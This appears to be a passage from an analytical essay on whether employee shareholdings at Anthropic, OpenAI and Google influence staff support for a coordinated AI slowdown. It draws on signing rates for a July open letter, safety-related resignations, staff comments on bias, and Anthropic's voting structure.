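Many of the comments do fit the capital argument, supporting a coordinated slowdown but not going first. "We can't do this unless everyone does," wrote Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic. Dylan Moore of OpenAI did not want the United States to slow down while competitors kept advancing. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, wrote that there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". The example employee would lose almost $1 million on average from a coordinated pause, so Bennett either expects a smaller effect on the shares or wasn't thinking about them.

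But staff at Google made the same case. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the US and all the labs see that the others want to slow down too. Another Google engineer, Jon Wolverton, blamed competition for holding back work on catastrophic risks. Google's shares depend on advertising and cloud computing as well as AI, so its engineers have much less to lose if one AI model falls behind. They share Anthropic's view that nobody can stop alone, so that view can't simply come from owning Anthropic shares.

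Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could also sign without defying their employers. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios, and Anthropic's chief executive signed. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have disliked publicity. Others presumably feared what future employers, colleagues or strangers online might think. If people worry about that when their own chief executive is on the list, career concerns probably deter many more from supporting an actual pause.

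### Signing rates at three companies

The AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the number of signers with LinkedIn headcounts on the evening of 28 July. Mowshowitz reproduces his figures. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports how the companies responded.

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed | Company's response | What its shares depend on |
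|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | Supportive | AI models |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | Supportive | AI models |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | No immediate reply | Advertising, cloud computing and AI |

These figures are rough because LinkedIn counts anyone who claims to work at a company, and some of Google's signers work outside DeepMind, its AI laboratory. But the gap is too large for these problems to explain all of it. To match Anthropic's rate, Google's 199 signers would have to come from a pool of only about 2,000 people.

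The ranking seems to support the catastrophe argument, because Anthropic's staff have most of their wealth in one AI company and signed most often. It fits poorly with a simple version of the capital argument. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose almost 2 per cent on the morning after Amodei's essay in September, so a slowdown seems to threaten Google's staff least. If owning shares discouraged people from signing the letter, Google's staff should have been the most willing to do so.

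Other differences between the companies could produce the same ranking. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to pursue their own view of AI safety, and they have recruited people who share it. Amodei's signature must have encouraged his staff, while Google's staff had no such signal from their company. Concentration can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's staff also have their equity in a single AI company, yet they signed at only a third of Anthropic's rate. Anthropic's stakes were probably larger, which could support the catastrophe argument, but three companies are too few to separate the effect of stake size from that of workplace culture.

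According to Mowshowitz, SpaceX's AI business was the one conspicuous absence. Its staff own shares in a company that also launches rockets, so they should have had fairly little financial reason to worry about an AI slowdown.

Comparing people within one company removes some of these differences. At least four of the seven founders who control Anthropic signed the letter: Dario Amodei, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah. Each held shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price in November. So at least 57 per cent of the founders, who had by far the most to lose, signed, compared with about 10 per cent of all staff. This would be more surprising if the letter had called for a unilateral pause, but it asked only for coordination, and a coordinated pause would cost the founders much less. Mowshowitz also thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, which would have raised the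 signing rate among them whatever they owned.

The other 96 per cent of staff at the three companies didn't sign. Some of them must have opposed the letter, but others may not have seen it or may have agreed with Soares that it was too weak.

### People who put their shares at risk

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, and he refused to sign. He said the equity he stood to lose was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, almost the same proportion as the example employee has in her company's shares.

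Both arguments about money predict that he would sign, because silence would have kept the shares and his criticism had little chance of making them safer. He gave more weight to being able to speak, even though under logarithmic utility, losing 85 per cent of one's wealth is as bad as losing half of it almost three times in a row.

Kokotajlo kept his shares. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity. But he expected to lose his when he made his decision, and that expectation is what matters for judging his motives.

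The agreement also shows why it is risky to draw conclusions from well-known people. Those who signed could not criticise OpenAI or mention that the agreement existed, so nobody outside the company could have told a contented former employee from one who had agreed to stay silent to keep their shares.

Jacob Coxon is the clearest case from 2026. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after four months as a researcher there, accusing it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". He explained in Axios' *Scoop* that no shares vested until staff had stayed six months, so he left two months too early to receive any. Anthropic listed on the stock market ten weeks after he quit.

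The size of his grant isn't public. If it was $4 million vesting evenly over four years, he would have received $500,000 by waiting two more months. Anyone leaving at that point, for any reason, would have lost the other $3.5 million. So the first instalment, not the whole grant, is the best measure of what he gave up to speak in September.

Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still owns shares in OpenAI. A slowdown that hurt only Anthropic, his latest employer, might raise the value of those shares, but he criticised both companies. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, and was concerned about what competition would lead it to do later.

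Coxon had signed the July letter six weeks earlier. People who thought the current pace was safe also signed it, which is another reason not to read much into any one signature.

Other researchers have left at less financial cost. Alex Turner left DeepMind in June 2026 and later said that Coxon was right. Jonathan Richard Schwarz left DeepMind after seven years and, Common Dreams reports, turned down offers from other AI companies. Axios points out that researchers who resigned from Google over safety had usually worked there for years, and presumably owned their shares outright and could sell them on any trading day. If money does keep worried staff quiet, more of them can be expected to leave Anthropic in 2027, once the lock-up ends and they can sell. If departures don't rise, either few of those who stayed were waiting for the money or few worried people remained.

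Staff who resign over safety are visible but rare. If 20 people had resigned over safety from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind in 2026, that would be about one in 1,300 of the staff Trask counted. Such departures show that money doesn't decide everything for everyone, but they can't show how it affects the staff who stay.

### Worried staff who stayed

Some staff who stayed agree with those who left. After Coxon's resignation, an Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that "it's what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). The newspaper drew on interviews with a dozen employees at several companies, six of whom said that some staff were urging senior executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. Others had formed groups such as the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which began as an unofficial project to strengthen safeguards.

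These employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for a pause while their companies prepared to go public. A pause costs staff the most just before they can sell their shares, so this is some of the best evidence against the capital argument. But nobody knows how many people were involved, what they owned, or whether they would have wanted their own company to stop alone. Employees who agree to talk to reporters about their worries are also likely to be more worried than most.

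Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that tests whether the company's safety methods work. According to Common Dreams, he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, although he considers the risk from present models low. He signed the July letter and still works at Anthropic. A critic might say that he can't believe his own estimate, or that his shares keep him there.

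One resignation barely changes the risk from advanced AI, and an employee who thinks careful research can reduce that risk has a good reason to stay and do the research. But an employee who stayed only for the shares could give the same reason, and might sincerely believe it.

### What staff say about their own bias

Anthropic employees have argued in public about whether their equity distorts their judgement. One wrote in an online discussion that it has little effect. This employee had often pressed the company to do things that would cost it money, and could not remember ever thinking about the shares while doing so. Friends, colleagues and a secure, high-status job seemed to the employee to be much stronger influences. The employee thought that even the choice between living in Berkeley and San Francisco probably affects people's views at least ten times as much as equity does.

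A reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, so not noticing an influence is poor evidence that it is absent. The experiments on self-serving bias support the reader, and the employee accepted that outsiders had good reason to be sceptical. But the point about colleagues is serious. OpenAI's staff in 2023 may well have signed because everyone around them was signing, and a company that paid only in cash would still have had that problem.

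Another employee, deciding whether to accept equity on joining Anthropic, took the conflict more seriously. This employee wrote that shares could bias a person's estimate of the danger, or make the best choice for a shareholder different from the best choice for the world. The employee thought the problem was worst for leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence. The employee still planned to accept the equity, for security, freedom and family, but to keep spending low enough to be comfortable leaving Anthropic or seeing the share price fall.

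Not relying on the money is a sensible precaution, because someone who doesn't need it has less reason to twist an argument to keep the money. But this takes willpower, and spending tends to rise with wealth.

Anthropic's founders and some of its staff have pledged large parts of their equity to charity. This weakens their personal motive to protect the share price, but they still want a high price so they can give more.

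Paying risk evaluators in cash rather than shares, as some critics want, would be a stronger remedy. The main objection is that colleagues are more likely to believe a recommendation to halt if they know the evaluator will lose a fortune by making it, and they will also see the evaluator as one of their own. In principle, a company should act on the estimate of risk regardless of how much it cost the person who made it, but in practice people notice who is making a sacrifice. The person who raised the objection still thought cash was better on balance.

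### When a stake makes a warning more believable

A rough calculation shows when owning shares makes a speaker more credible. Suppose half of all staff believe a pause is necessary, half doubt it, and 40 per cent of the believers say so in public. How far a listener should trust such a statement depends on how many doubters would say the same thing without meaning it.

| Who calls for a pause | Doubters who would say it anyway | Chance that the speaker believes it |
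|---|---|---|
| Someone without shares | 10% | 80% |
| Someone whose shares would fall in a pause | 2% | 95% |
| Someone whose shares rise when AI sounds powerful | 20% | 67% |

The percentages are invented, but other percentages would give a similar pattern. A stake makes a speaker more credible to listeners who think her warning will cost her money, and less credible to those who think it is advertising.

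Outsiders often suspect that staff warnings about AI are advertising, and Coxon felt the need to say that his was "not a marketing stunt". The jump in Anthropic's shares on the day it delayed its next model will have confirmed some people's suspicions, whatever caused it. Colleagues know that a long halt would hurt everyone's shares, so an employee who argues for one is more persuasive if she owns as much as they do. Giving up shares, as Coxon did, therefore helps most with the public, but an employee trying to persuade colleagues may do better to keep them.

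A stake adds much less credibility to support for a coordinated pause, because such a pause might cost the holder very little. When founders with $20 billion each ask for rules that would bind all their competitors, listeners can't tell from the size of the stake whether the founders fear extinction or being overtaken.

### What staff shares can decide

Staff at Anthropic can't vote for or against a pause. Executives and directors decide on training, and shareholders mainly vote to elect directors. If every option and RSU became an ordinary share, staff would own about 15 per cent of the company. But ordinary shares carry only 49.9 per cent of the votes on most matters, so staff would have about 8 per cent of the votes. The example employee, who owns one in every 110,000 shares, would have about one vote in 220,000.

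The founders' votes are far more concentrated. According to Financial Express, each of the seven has one vote on how to use their joint Class F share, so any four can direct a majority of the votes on general matters. Four founders are known to have signed the July letter, which would be enough to direct that majority.

Staff might matter more in a dispute with the trust that elects most of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, only through the directors it chooses. Those directors could in principle order a pause that the founders opposed. Staff's Class E shares carry votes on only a few issues, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

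In that case, people with most of their wealth in Anthropic's shares would help decide whether a pause ordered by the directors stood. They would vote in secret or in a crowd, with little risk to their careers, so the vote would be a cleaner test of the capital argument than any letter so far. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's staff could help overturn a board's decision by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign.
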